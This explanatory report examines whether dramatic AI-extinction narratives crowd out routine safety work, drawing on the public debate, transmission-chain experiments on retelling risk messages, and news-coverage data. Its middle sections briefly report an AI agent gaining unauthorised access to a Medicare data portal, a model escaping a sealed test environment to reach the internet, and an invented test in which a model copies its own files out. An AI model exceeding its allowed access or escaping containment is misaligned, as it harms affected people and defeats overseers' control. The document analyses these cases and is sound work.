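# Whether dramatic risk narratives crowd out unglamorous but effective AI safety work

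## What is being claimed, and what would have to be true

AI safety, in its simplest definition, is work to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of it is routine safety work, which is incremental and seldom makes news. Engineers test a model before its release, attack it on purpose to find weak points (red-teaming), log incidents, patch security holes and correct failures that users have reported.

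Catastrophe narratives are much better known. They are accounts of AI risk centred on human extinction, loss of control or mass death. People who take them seriously often speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects.

Since at least 2023, critics have argued that frightening stories about future machines use up attention, money and talent that would otherwise go into making present systems safer. This is a claim about cause and effect, so it could be true or false whether or not the stories are accurate.

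### The complaint in 2023 and in 2026

The argument took its present form in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May Geoffrey Hinton, who helped found the methods behind modern AI, left Google to warn that the technology might destroy humanity. Later that month hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

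Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, objected in the week of Hinton's departure, in the Fast Company interview *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Whittaker said that talk of conscious machines was "distracting us from what's real on the ground", above all from the handful of corporations that control the technology. Whittaker also said that Hinton had shown no solidarity when Google pushed out people who raised concerns about harms already happening. A month later, *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reported a speech in Berlin in which Whittaker made the same case and named issues the public was supposedly missing, including bias, disinformation and the scanning of private phones.

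Others made similar arguments around the same time. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and focus on today's problems. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing, said in June that the science-fiction story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". The most prominent example was a *Nature* editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

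Price and Connelly (2023) replied to *Nature* within weeks. In *Nature and the Machines*, they argued that it is absurd to assume people cannot worry about two things at once. Both have helped to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they had a stake in the answer. They added that the dangers are connected, since a mental health crisis fed by addictive algorithms would make every other threat harder to handle. Brauner and Chan similarly argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* that August, that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction.

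The reply is correct, but it establishes only that concern for several dangers can grow together. Front-page space and a minister's time are still limited, and a team of twelve engineers that wants to do two jobs may have time for only one.

The charge became prominent again in September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers, one of whom had just resigned, warned publicly of human extinction and several chief executives called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard found the timing suspicious because public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. On the same day, the science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, listed fraud,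 deepfakes and copyright violation as dangers that need urgent legislation. Ball accepted that the two researchers were sincere.

The psychologist Steven Pinker joined in at the end of the month with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), which called most of the extinction scenarios preposterous. The magazine Quillette published it with the line that AI's dangers are real "but doomerism may be counterproductive". In a long November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker promised to separate AI safety from AI doom. He was again responding to Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Yet the first of Pinker's arguments that Alexander (2026) tried to answer in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* is about what intelligence is and whether it can keep rising, not about where effort goes.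 People often make the charge of distraction as part of a dispute over how large the danger is, and those who have made up their minds about the danger tend to treat the charge as settled too.

### Three claims in one complaint

At least three different things can be meant by saying that doom talk does harm.

The best known of the three claims is the distraction hypothesis, which holds that catastrophe narratives reduce concern for current harms from AI, such as fraud, biased decisions and false information. Whittaker, *Nature* and Lennard all make this claim. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* goes further and calls the diversion of attention "very intentional political work". It notes that Britain built a government institute around extreme risks, but concedes that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms and gives a section to future ones, so at least one legislature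 has addressed both. Researchers have studied the distraction hypothesis more than the other two claims, partly because a survey experiment can test it cheaply.

A different claim is that catastrophe narratives displace routine safety work, whatever danger that work addresses. The people who lose out would include some who themselves fear catastrophe and spend their days on access controls and test suites. This claim matters most to this report's question, but few critics state it separately. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) states it most plainly. In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing Medicare's public inbox. Korman argues that the real danger from AI is mundane security failures like this one, and that the fixation on superintelligence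 makes that danger worse.

Korman argues that those who expect extinction imagine a machine clever enough to get around any security control. If that is what superintelligence means, then by definition no control can hold it, and cybersecurity can do very little to prevent extinction. On this view, prevention depends on alignment, the attempt to build AI systems whose goals match what people want. The warnings that reach the public are therefore mostly about slow progress on alignment, with little about failed controls at the laboratories. As evidence, Korman quotes an OpenAI researcher, known online as Roon, who wrote that containment by human ingenuity will fail and that in the long run the only recourse is to make the systems not want to do bad things.

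That is good evidence of what one insider believes, but weak evidence that any laboratory has cut its security work as a result. A late email to a public inbox is poor incident reporting, though carelessness, haste or legal caution would explain it just as well as a preoccupation with godlike AI.

Ball also describes an OpenAI model that was supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment but reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Many news reports said it had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who gave a duller account in which OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and its engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. The vivid version pushed this boring cause out of the coverage, but that doesn't show whether it also drew anyone away from fixing the cause.

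The last of the three is about investors. If a technology could wipe out civilisation it must be very powerful, so Ball suggests that alarm may work as a sales pitch. Lennard raises the same suspicion, and the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, holds that doom talk has made the leading companies richer. Whether this is true doesn't settle whether routine safety work has suffered. A richer company can afford a larger security team, and routine work could have suffered even if doom talk made no company richer.

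Work on current harms can shrink without routine safety work shrinking, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a laboratory's directors, afraid of an AI takeover, move ten engineers from auditing a hiring tool for bias to securing the computers that store the laboratory's models. Work on a current harm loses ten people, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, but routine safety work as a whole loses nobody because it includes both jobs. If the directors instead move ten engineers from patching those computers to theoretical research on the values of a future superintelligence, routine safety work shrinks and the hiring tool keeps all its auditors.

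Sorting real work into these categories is harder, because people in the field disagree about what it includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad definition given at the start, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI. They find that researchers and organisations often speak as if the field concerned only catastrophic risks from future systems, which leaves work on bias, misinformation and privacy at its margins. They argue that how the field is defined influences who works together, which research people take seriously and whom governments consult. Many of the methods they describe, including red-teaming, help against both small and large harms. A count of routine safety work therefore has to be based on the kind of work done, because counting by the danger named in a grant application will mislead.

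### From a vivid story to neglected work

For catastrophe narratives to crowd out effective routine work in the way critics usually describe, four things have to hold:

1. Vivid content spreads better than dull content.
2. It takes attention away from other content, instead of adding to the total.
3. Money and labour follow attention.
4. The work that loses out would have been effective.

The claim about spreading has the longest history of scientific research. Psychologists use the term content bias for a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of information more than others because of what it says, regardless of who says it. They can measure it with a transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant retells a message to the next and researchers record what is kept, lost or changed. Dread risks, such as nuclear accidents, are dangers that people see as uncontrollable,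 involuntary, deadly and catastrophic. Extinction by AI also has these traits, whereas an unpatched server has few of them.

Still, content cannot be the whole explanation. Ball returned to the subject in October with *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which pointed out that the September warnings contained nothing new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book on the danger in 2014, and Stephen Hawking had repeated the warning for years. If much the same message spreads modestly in one year and everywhere in another, something else must explain the difference, perhaps the messenger or the audience's mood.

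The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, offers a simple model of how attention to one field affects attention to another. Two neighbouring fields, A and B, together make up C, all serious thinking about what AI will do to society. A might be research on existential risk and B research on current harms. If the total attention to C is fixed, every gain for A is a loss for B. But alarm about A may convince people that the whole of C matters. Total attention then grows, some of the increase goes to B, and B may end up with more than it had before. Häggström, who sympathises with the study of existential risk, calls the direction of the effect an empirical question and thinks the critics' certainty is premature. The model also applies if B is routine safety work.

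Money and labour may depend only loosely on attention, or hardly at all. A bank patches its software because of thieves and regulators, and would do so even in a year without headlines about AI. It also matters whose attention shifts. Newspaper readers do not decide how a laboratory assigns its staff, though the laboratory's directors and donors may read the same newspaper.

Korman describes a way that dramatic risk narratives could crowd out safety work without involving the public. A research director who comes to believe that no control can hold a superintelligence can lose interest in security without any media coverage. In that case the narrative does its damage by changing the director's view of which remedies work, and data on clicks and press coverage would not capture this effect.

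The critics' complaint also assumes that the displaced routine work was more useful, at the margin, than whatever replaced it. Many who expect catastrophe deny this, at least for the dangers they fear most. If Roon is right about containment, moving people from security to alignment is a sensible choice, even if it crowds out security work.

Each link depends on the ones before it, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each link had a 70% chance of holding given the earlier ones, all four would have about a 24% chance of holding together. That figure covers only this route and excludes others, such as Korman's.

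Stories of disaster can also send people towards dull work. Price and Connelly recall the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals, had warned managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order". His warning was dramatic, but on the eve of the launch his team asked for a delay until the weather warmed up. Had the managers heeded such a warning, it would have brought effort to an unglamorous component. Whether a dramatic story draws people towards such work may depend largely on the remedy it proposes.

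### Less than it would otherwise have had

Crowding out means that one activity gets less attention, money or labour than it would have had without another. Crowding in means that it gets more. Testing either claim means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the other activity. Public arguments about AI safety usually compare this year with last year, or one part of a budget with another, which doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

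A hypothetical company spends 100 units on safety, half of it on routine work. After a year of alarming headlines, the safety budget rises to 160 and the share for routine work falls to 40%. Spending on routine work has risen from 50 to 64 even though its share has fallen, so critics and defenders of dramatic risk narratives can each cite a correct figure.

Neither has shown what the alarm did. For that one has to know what the company would have spent in a quiet year. Assume that routine work would have kept its half share. The answer then turns on how large the budget would have been without the alarm:

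| Safety budget without the alarm | Routine work without the alarm | Routine work with the alarm | Effect on routine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 64 | gain of 14 |
| 128 | 64 | 64 | none |
| 160 | 80 | 64 | loss of 16 |

If the headlines caused all of the growth, they crowded routine work in, and its share fell only because other work grew faster. If the budget would have reached 160 anyway, because the company was selling more and had more to protect, routine work grew but received 16 less than it would have without the headlines. The headlines made no difference to routine work if the budget would otherwise have reached 128. These comparisons also assume that routine work would have kept its half share without the headlines. Cheaper automated testing, for example, might have reduced that share anyway.

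Spending can also rise while the amount of labour it buys falls. Suppose the new funding pushes up safety engineers' pay by 30%. The 64 then buys only as much labour as about 49 did before, slightly less than the original 50. Trained people may be the closest thing in this field to Häggström's fixed pool, at least for the few years it takes to train more.

Showing that dramatic warnings crowd out other safety work requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the warnings. Experiments can make this comparison for what people repeat and worry about, because researchers can choose at random who reads a warning. Nobody assigns budgets or careers at random, so evidence about those has to come from records of what funders paid for before and after the warnings, comparisons with fields that had no such warnings, and researchers' accounts of what they would have worked on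 instead.

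## What is kept and lost when people retell a warning

Psychologists' main test of whether vivid content spreads better than dull content is the transmission chain, which works like the children's game of telephone. A researcher first lists the pieces of information in a text. One participant reads the text, puts it away and retells it, in speech or writing, to a second, who never sees the original. Coders then check each version for pieces that survived, changed or were added.

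The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method in the early 1930s with a Native American story, which his British participants gradually reshaped to suit their own culture. A single chain is weak evidence, because one forgetful person near the start can lose half the message for everyone who follows. Researchers therefore pass the same text through several chains and look for changes that recur, so the number of chains in an experiment matters more than the number of people.

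A standard chain mainly tests what people take in and recall. Many warnings about AI instead reach the public through newsrooms, which select what to report, and through posts that software copies word for word. Someone sharing a post only has to decide that it is worth passing on. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (2022) treats recalling and sharing as separate steps and tests the same material in both, because content that does well in one may not do well in the other.

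### Ten people discuss an antibacterial agent

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) report what they describe as the first experiment on how retelling changes information about a risk. The topic was triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute. In each of 15 chains, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google's results, then talked about triclosan face to face with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on, for up to ten people.

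Facts were often lost or distorted in the retelling. The researchers counted 61 separate pieces of information across all the conversations. In one chain described in detail, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen of those reached the next position in the chain, and three reached the last, all three distorted. People in that chain also added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. The chains also diverged in topic, with one ending on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage.

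Moussaïd and colleagues also classified each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Positive sentences disappeared faster than negative ones. The curves they fitted to their data imply that, between the first and tenth positions in the chain, the number of negative sentences fell to about 24% of its initial level and the number of positive ones to about 11%. Listeners near the end of a chain therefore heard much less about triclosan than those near the beginning, and a larger share of what they heard was negative.

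When the researchers sorted the 61 pieces by subject, they found no significant difference in how fast each kind disappeared. People dropped side effects at about the same rate as personal anecdotes or information on where triclosan is found. The pattern looks like a content bias towards danger, but these results don't fit that explanation. People kept the general verdict on triclosan even as the particular reasons for it changed.

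The verdict lasted because people adjusted what they said to fit what they thought. Participants who rated the risk higher tended to drop reassuring sentences and stress alarming ones, and those who rated it lower tended to do the opposite. What they heard also moved their own ratings. Moussaïd and colleagues describe that movement with a simple equation:

new rating = old rating + s × (signal − old rating)

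Ratings run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). The signal is the number of negative sentences a person hears divided by the total number of negative and positive sentences. The researchers estimated s, the strength of the influence, at 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.3 and hears a message with a signal of 0.8 moves up by 0.45 × 0.5, to about 0.53, and will then tend to give the next person a more alarming account than they would have before.

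Most of the evidence that judgements grow extreme comes from computer simulations built on this equation. In the simulations, after 50 retellings, a neutral message became strongly alarming among people who were already worried and strongly reassuring among people who were not. If the model is right, retelling exaggerates whatever a group already believes, so a warning about AI would become more alarming among people who fear AI and less so among people who don't.

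The material given to the first person in every chain was also fairly alarming. The six articles presented opposing views, but *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020), which reused them, classed 36% of their statements as negative, 9% as positive and the rest as neutral.

Popovic and colleagues looked at one link of such a chain. Each of 141 people read the articles and wrote a message for somebody else. About half had just taken a standard stress test, giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of two straight-faced interviewers. Reading the articles raised concern about triclosan by 23 points out of 100 in the calm group but by only 11 in the stressed group. The stressed group's messages were also less negative: 37% of their statements were negative, compared with 43% in the calm group. The researchers link the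 smaller rise in concern to the stress hormone cortisol, which may dull the response to bad news for a while after a stressful event. However, people who said they felt stressed were more concerned about triclosan. The researchers also caution that the speech had nothing to do with triclosan, and that stress caused by the danger itself might have the opposite effect.

The calm group's messages contained more judgements, both positive and negative, than the articles did, and fewer neutral facts. About 77% of those judgements were negative, compared with about 80% in the articles, so one retelling made the message more opinionated but not more one-sided. If amplification happens with these articles, it has to build up later in the chain.

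### Nuclear energy and food additives

Extinction by AI is a dread risk in a way that triclosan hardly is. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether dread affects retelling by comparing nuclear energy with food additives, which their participants found less worrying. They ran 14 chains, seven on each topic, with eight positions in each chain. The first person read four articles with a balance of good and bad points and wrote a message for the next. After the fifth person, every chain split into two branches of three people, for a total of 11 people per chain and 154 in all. The sixth person in each branch received the fifth person's message, and in one of the branches they also received the original articles.

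For each message the researchers calculated the proportion of negative statements:

ω⁻ₚ = n⁻ₚ / (n⁻ₚ + n⁺ₚ)

Here p is the position in the chain, n⁻ₚ is the number of negative statements in the message written there, and n⁺ₚ is the number of positive ones. Neutral statements don't count, so a message with six negative statements and two positive ones scores 6/8, or 75%, however many neutral ones it contains. The proportion can rise while the number of negative statements falls, if the number of positive ones falls proportionally faster.

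This experiment is more relevant to routine safety work than its topics suggest, because Jagiello and Hills counted a statement as positive if it mentioned a benefit, a reassuring anecdote or any form of risk mitigation. One of their examples is a sentence about government regulation of radioactive waste disposal. By the same rule, a sentence about testing an AI model before its release would be positive. But they did not report mitigation separately, so one can't tell whether it survived retelling better or worse than the economic benefits of power stations.

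Messages became more negative as they moved along the chain. On average, 74% of statements about nuclear energy and 65% of those about food additives were negative. When the sixth person also received the original balanced articles, they distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who saw only the message. In the nuclear chains, however, seeing the articles did not significantly reduce negativity, which stayed well above its level at the first position.

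It is safer to conclude that people wrote more negatively about nuclear energy throughout the chain than that dread made messages turn negative faster. Jagiello and Hills report a more rapid increase in negativity for the dreaded topic, which should widen the gap between the two topics along the chain. But their test for this interaction between dread and chain position was not significant (p = 0.622, where researchers usually want a value below 0.05). Position had a significant effect in the nuclear chains and not in the food chains, but that alone doesn't show that the two effects differ.

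Even that may have little to do with dread. Each condition used only one topic, so any difference between nuclear energy and food additives could explain the gap, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, which both featured in the articles. The participants came from circles around two universities and were on average in their early twenties. The comparison of 74% with 65% also treats all 154 messages as independent, but everyone after the first person in a chain was responding to an earlier message, so the comparison is in effect between two groups of seven chains. The finding about renewed information in the nuclear chains also rests on seven chains, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

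Participants rated their topic as more dangerous after the experiment than before, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Nuclear energy, the dreaded topic, produced more negative messages than food additives, but the rise in ratings did not differ between the two. Participants who already knew more about their topic changed their minds less.

### Bad events, threats and reassurance

Those two experiments can't separate a taste for bad news in general from an interest in danger. *The sky is falling* (Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, 2017) studied bad news in general, using 92 chains of four people each. Its story follows a young woman on a flight to Australia and includes good events, such as a move to business class, and bad ones, such as a seat close to a man with a nasty cold. The bad events survived retelling better than the good ones. As the story travelled, people also resolved ambiguous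 events for the worse, such as one in which a man takes an old woman's bag and could be either helping her or stealing it.

In *Origins of sinister rumors*, Blaine and Boyer (2018) distinguished threats from other bad news. Participants read about consumer products and passed on information. For a new running shoe, one statement described a danger (the strap can cause sprained ankles), another described something merely unpleasant (the fabric may smell), and others were neutral. In three chain studies, people preferred to pass on the threats, and neither negativity nor emotion in general explained the preference. It persisted even when the threats were presented as very unlikely. In a fourth study, people showed the same preference when choosing what information to receive. The American Council on Science and Health cautioned in a summary that the samples were small and came from a pool of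 paid online volunteers.

A preference for retelling threats doesn't obviously favour extinction over smaller dangers, since a sprained ankle is a threat too, and it is about as mundane as a software bug. "Strangers can read your medical records through this chatbot" should also be passed on readily. The preference works against information with no danger in it, such as how often a team reruns its tests. If that is right, current harms are less likely than routine safety work to be lost in retelling, at least when people describe those harms as threats to someone.

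Results from other chain studies partly agree. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021) reports that negative emotional content had one of the strongest advantages of any type of content, and that information relevant to survival also did well. But Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'*, found that morally good material spread better than material that was only emotionally arousing. A story about an engineer who refused to approve an unsafe release might therefore spread well even with no disaster in it.

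Reassurance can also spread faster than warnings. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants linked in a network could send one another signals of danger or safety while a simulated disaster might be on its way. Safe signals spread faster, so false reassurance spread faster than true warnings. In a follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (2022), participants played several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false reassurance reached more people than warnings did in the first round, but warnings reached more people in later rounds. These games test something different from the chains, because a bare signal isn't a vivid story, but they are evidence against a simple rule that danger always spreads best.

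### Why people would favour threats

A bias towards threats can be useful. Samore, who studied belief in rumours, gives the usual reason in *The Effect of Induced Fear on Culturally Transmitted Credulity Assessments*. Ignoring a true warning is a worse mistake than believing a false one, because it may lead to death rather than some wasted effort. Blaine and Boyer likewise attribute their results to evolved systems for detecting threats and managing errors.

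Suppose someone says there is a snake on the path. A detour takes 1 unit of effort, and a bite is as bad as spending 1,000. The detour is worthwhile if the chance of a bite is above 1 in 1,000, so a sensible walker will heed many false alarms. This would explain why Blaine and Boyer's participants kept passing on threats they knew to be unlikely. Mentioning danger may also make the speaker seem knowledgeable. In *Threat-related information suggests competence*, Boyer and Parren describe five studies in which they asked people which of two sources knew more when only one had mentioned a threat. People tended to choose the source that had.

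Both explanations are plausible, though a chain experiment can't confirm that evolution produced the preference, since people could also learn it from experience. In the snake example, the bias is useful because the precaution is easy and everybody knows what it is. Stopping AI research for several years is expensive, so whether it is worth doing depends heavily on the actual probability of disaster. And few people who hear that an AI system might escape from a laboratory know what anyone should do about it. They need to hear about remedies, but in these experiments that information would usually count as positive and fade faster.

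Dull practices can also spread because people tend to copy behaviour that works, a tendency Stubbersfield (2022) lists as payoff bias in a review of content biases. An engineer who watches a colleague's test catch a serious fault has a good reason to adopt the test, and can copy the code exactly without having to remember it. Chain experiments with students and strangers do not include this kind of copying.

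### When a language model does the retelling

People now use language models, the systems behind chatbots, for much of their summarising and rewriting. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT the materials from five experiments with people, including the flight to Australia and the running shoes. They asked it to shorten each text, then to shorten the result, for three steps in all. ChatGPT kept more bad events than good ones. The bias was even stronger for threats, which it kept at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements about the products. Most of the change came in the first step.

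That result is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers ran only five chains per text and warned that the findings might not apply to later models. Several groups have since run chains with newer models. None of the studies described below repeated the threat test, but their results suggest that retellings are unlikely to become more alarming in general.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts along chains of 50 steps, using six language models. Abusive language disappeared almost at once, and when the task was to rephrase a text, the balance of positive and negative feeling stayed roughly the same. Looser instructions, such as to take inspiration from the text, made the results more positive, so the wording of the request matters. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines an experiment in which language models passed on rumours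 very accurately, and attributes this to an instruction to be as accurate as possible.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, and asked it only to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They repeated this for 100 steps in each of 100 separate chains and tracked 26 details from the article. On average, about nine details (34%) survived, and most of the losses came within 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Sums of money and counts held up well, while percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to" disappeared within about three steps.

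Emotion faded as well. Ghafouri and Ferrara used posts about starting a new job, and the most excited ones lost more than three points on a seven-point scale of intensity. Anxiety lasted unexpectedly well, and 96% of the anxious posts still read as mainly anxious after 100 steps. But when the researchers then asked Gemini to write the message for a human reader, only 27% still read that way, and most of the rest had turned hopeful. If warnings about AI behave like these posts, which they may not, Gemini would be more likely to soothe its readers than to frighten them.

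Retelling might still make a speculative warning sound firmer. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a statement's certainty as to lower it. The effect accumulated in the radiology sentences, where Claude 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, however, very confident texts became less confident and hedged texts became more confident, so all of them ended up near the middle. The two results are compatible if Belem and colleagues' sentences were mostly cautious to begin with. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained words such as "suggests".

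### A prediction for a warning about AI

None of the experiments above used a message about AI risk. What follows is therefore a prediction from triclosan, nuclear energy and running shoes, and somebody would have to run the chains to find out whether it is right. Take this invented paragraph:

> Some researchers think that a future AI system might copy itself out of a laboratory and could eventually wipe out humanity. Before each release, the company's engineers give the model 400 chances to copy its own files. In the latest round, it succeeded three times. The engineers corrected two access settings and reran all the tests, and the model never succeeded.

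The paragraph makes three negative statements (the escape, the extinction and the three successes) and three positive ones (the testing, the correction and the clean result). Its proportion of negative statements is 50%. If members of the public retold it, the experiments suggest something like this:

| Part of the paragraph | Predicted fate | Grounds for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI could wipe out humanity | Survives longest | Blaine and Boyer on threats |
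| "Some researchers think", "might", "eventually" | Disappears early | Ghafouri and Ferrara and Belem and colleagues, though only for language models |
| The model copied its files three times | Survives in a vaguer and more sinister form | Bebbington and colleagues on ambiguous events |
| 400 chances, two access settings | Mostly disappears | Moussaïd and colleagues on the loss of detail |
| The correction and the clean result | Fades before the danger does | Moussaïd and colleagues and Jagiello and Hills on positive statements |

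The curves from the triclosan experiment give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If the first person repeats all six statements, half of them negative, then on average about 0.7 negative statements and 0.3 positive ones would remain by the tenth person. That is roughly one statement, and the negative share would have risen from 50% to about 69%. The tenth person might hear that an AI escaped during a test and could kill everyone, but in about a third of cases the remaining statement would be one of the reassuring ones.

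Security engineers would probably retell the paragraph differently, because they know what an access setting is and would find the correction interesting. Jagiello and Hills found that people with more prior knowledge wrote less negative messages, and in simulations by Moussaïd and colleagues, a group that starts out unworried makes the message more reassuring. After ten engineers had retold it, the story might be that the company had a permissions bug and fixed it. This matters for the complaint about crowding out because people with technical knowledge decide much of what a laboratory works on, and the experiments are less informative about them than about the public.

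### Whether one message displaces another

If people retelling the warning dropped the testing procedure but kept the claim about extinction, as predicted, that would not show that the extinction claim caused the loss. Nearly everything is lost in a chain of ten people, and an account of 400 file-copying tests might be lost just as quickly if the warning never mentioned extinction.

As with safety budgets, the relevant comparison is between results with and without the other message. A researcher would send the procedure down some chains alone and down others with the extinction scenario. If the procedure reached the end of 30% of the chains alone and 10% with the scenario, the scenario would have lowered its survival rate by 20 percentage points. The procedure could also survive less often alone, if the danger gives people a reason to remember it.

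Ghafouri and Ferrara used Gemini to compare how well arguments survive retelling alone and alongside others. They passed each of eight arguments about housing and campus speakers through chains of retellings, first by itself and then in a text with three others, and measured how many of its key ideas remained. The environmental case for denser housing, which they classed as a weak argument, kept 34% of its ideas alone and 14% with the others. An argument about a university's reputation fell from 38% to 15%. One of the strong arguments, the threat that a speaker might bring violence to campus, kept 28% alone and 29% with the others. On average, weak arguments kept 15 percentage points less in the combined text than alone, and strong ones three points less, but with only eight arguments the difference was not statistically significant. This is suggestive evidence that strong arguments can displace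 weak ones as a summary shrinks. Moussaïd and colleagues and Jagiello and Hills did not make this comparison in their chains with people.

A precaution can also drop out of a retold warning without losing support. Hills (2018) writes that selection for negative information "crowds out potential benefits", meaning that people hear less about the benefits. This does not show whether people then want less money or labour to go to routine safety work. Most airline passengers couldn't describe how a mechanic inspects an engine, but they want the inspections to continue, partly because they can picture a crash. Somebody who has forgotten all 400 tests and remembers only that AI might wipe out humanity could easily be more willing to pay for testing than before. Moussaïd and colleagues, and Jagiello and Hills, asked participants how dangerous triclosan, nuclear energy or food additives seemed, but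 not which precautions they would support.

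## Which risks the news selects, and how much AI coverage concerns catastrophe

Editors decide which warnings about AI most people hear and can repeat. Dramatic stories would crowd out duller ones in the news only if editors both preferred drama in general and gave catastrophe a large share of their AI coverage. There is strong evidence for the general preference, but the evidence up to October 2024, when the best counts end, mostly suggests that catastrophe gets only a small share of AI coverage.

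### What people die of and what they read about

In 1979 the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared causes of death with their coverage in two local newspapers, in Oregon and Massachusetts. In a passage that *Charting Death* quotes, they report about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases combined. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long as those on deaths from disease or accidents. According to *Medicine in the Popular Press*, people's estimates of what kills Americans correlated strongly with how often newspapers reported each cause, but not with the mortality statistics. The correlation doesn't prove that the newspapers misled anyone, since a murder may stick in the minds of reporters and readers alike.

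The pattern has lasted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with that year's coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It covers 15 causes that account for about three quarters of all deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths from these causes but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics.

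Terrorism's share of coverage in the *New York Times* was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths, but this ratio compares American deaths with articles about deaths anywhere. Only 16 people died from terrorism in the United States that year. Acisu (2025) explains in a methods note under the same title that the team also counted articles about terrorism in conflicts, and Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The general skew doesn't depend on this ratio. When Acisu repeated the searches on more than 200 American news sources, cancer and COVID-19 received more coverage and terrorism slightly less, but the overall distribution was still much closer to that of the three outlets than to that of actual deaths.

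The Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* reports a similar pattern over a longer period. Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate at the school, searched 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020 for 14 causes of death. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Per death, terrorism received about 11,600 times as much coverage as heart disease.

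Isch also found that articles on chronic disease usually emphasised how individuals could change their behaviour, while those on sensational risks focused more on policy. If AI coverage follows the same pattern, stories about catastrophe will tend to include calls for legislation. Laws can require testing and incident reports, so these dramatic stories might also lead to some routine safety work.

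Editors also cover some dull subjects. Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, looked at underlying causes such as tobacco and poor diet. In one of the two news databases they searched, the rank correlation between deaths and coverage was −0.02, or practically no relationship. Tobacco received the least coverage although it accounted for nearly 16% of deaths in 2017. Poor diet received the most, ahead of motor vehicles and firearms, presumably because readers can change what they eat.

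Our World in Data gives a sensible reason why news coverage will never match deaths, and doesn't argue that it should. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. Much routine safety work is hard to report for the same reason, especially when it goes well. If a model passes the same tests this month as last month, a reporter has nothing new to write about.

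### What a negative word is worth

Editors also respond to what readers click on. Experiments at Upworthy, an American site that became famous for its headlines in the early 2010s, provide unusually good evidence about this. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to different visitors at random and compared their click-through rates (clicks divided by the number of times the headline was displayed). In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They registered their hypotheses before they received the main data.

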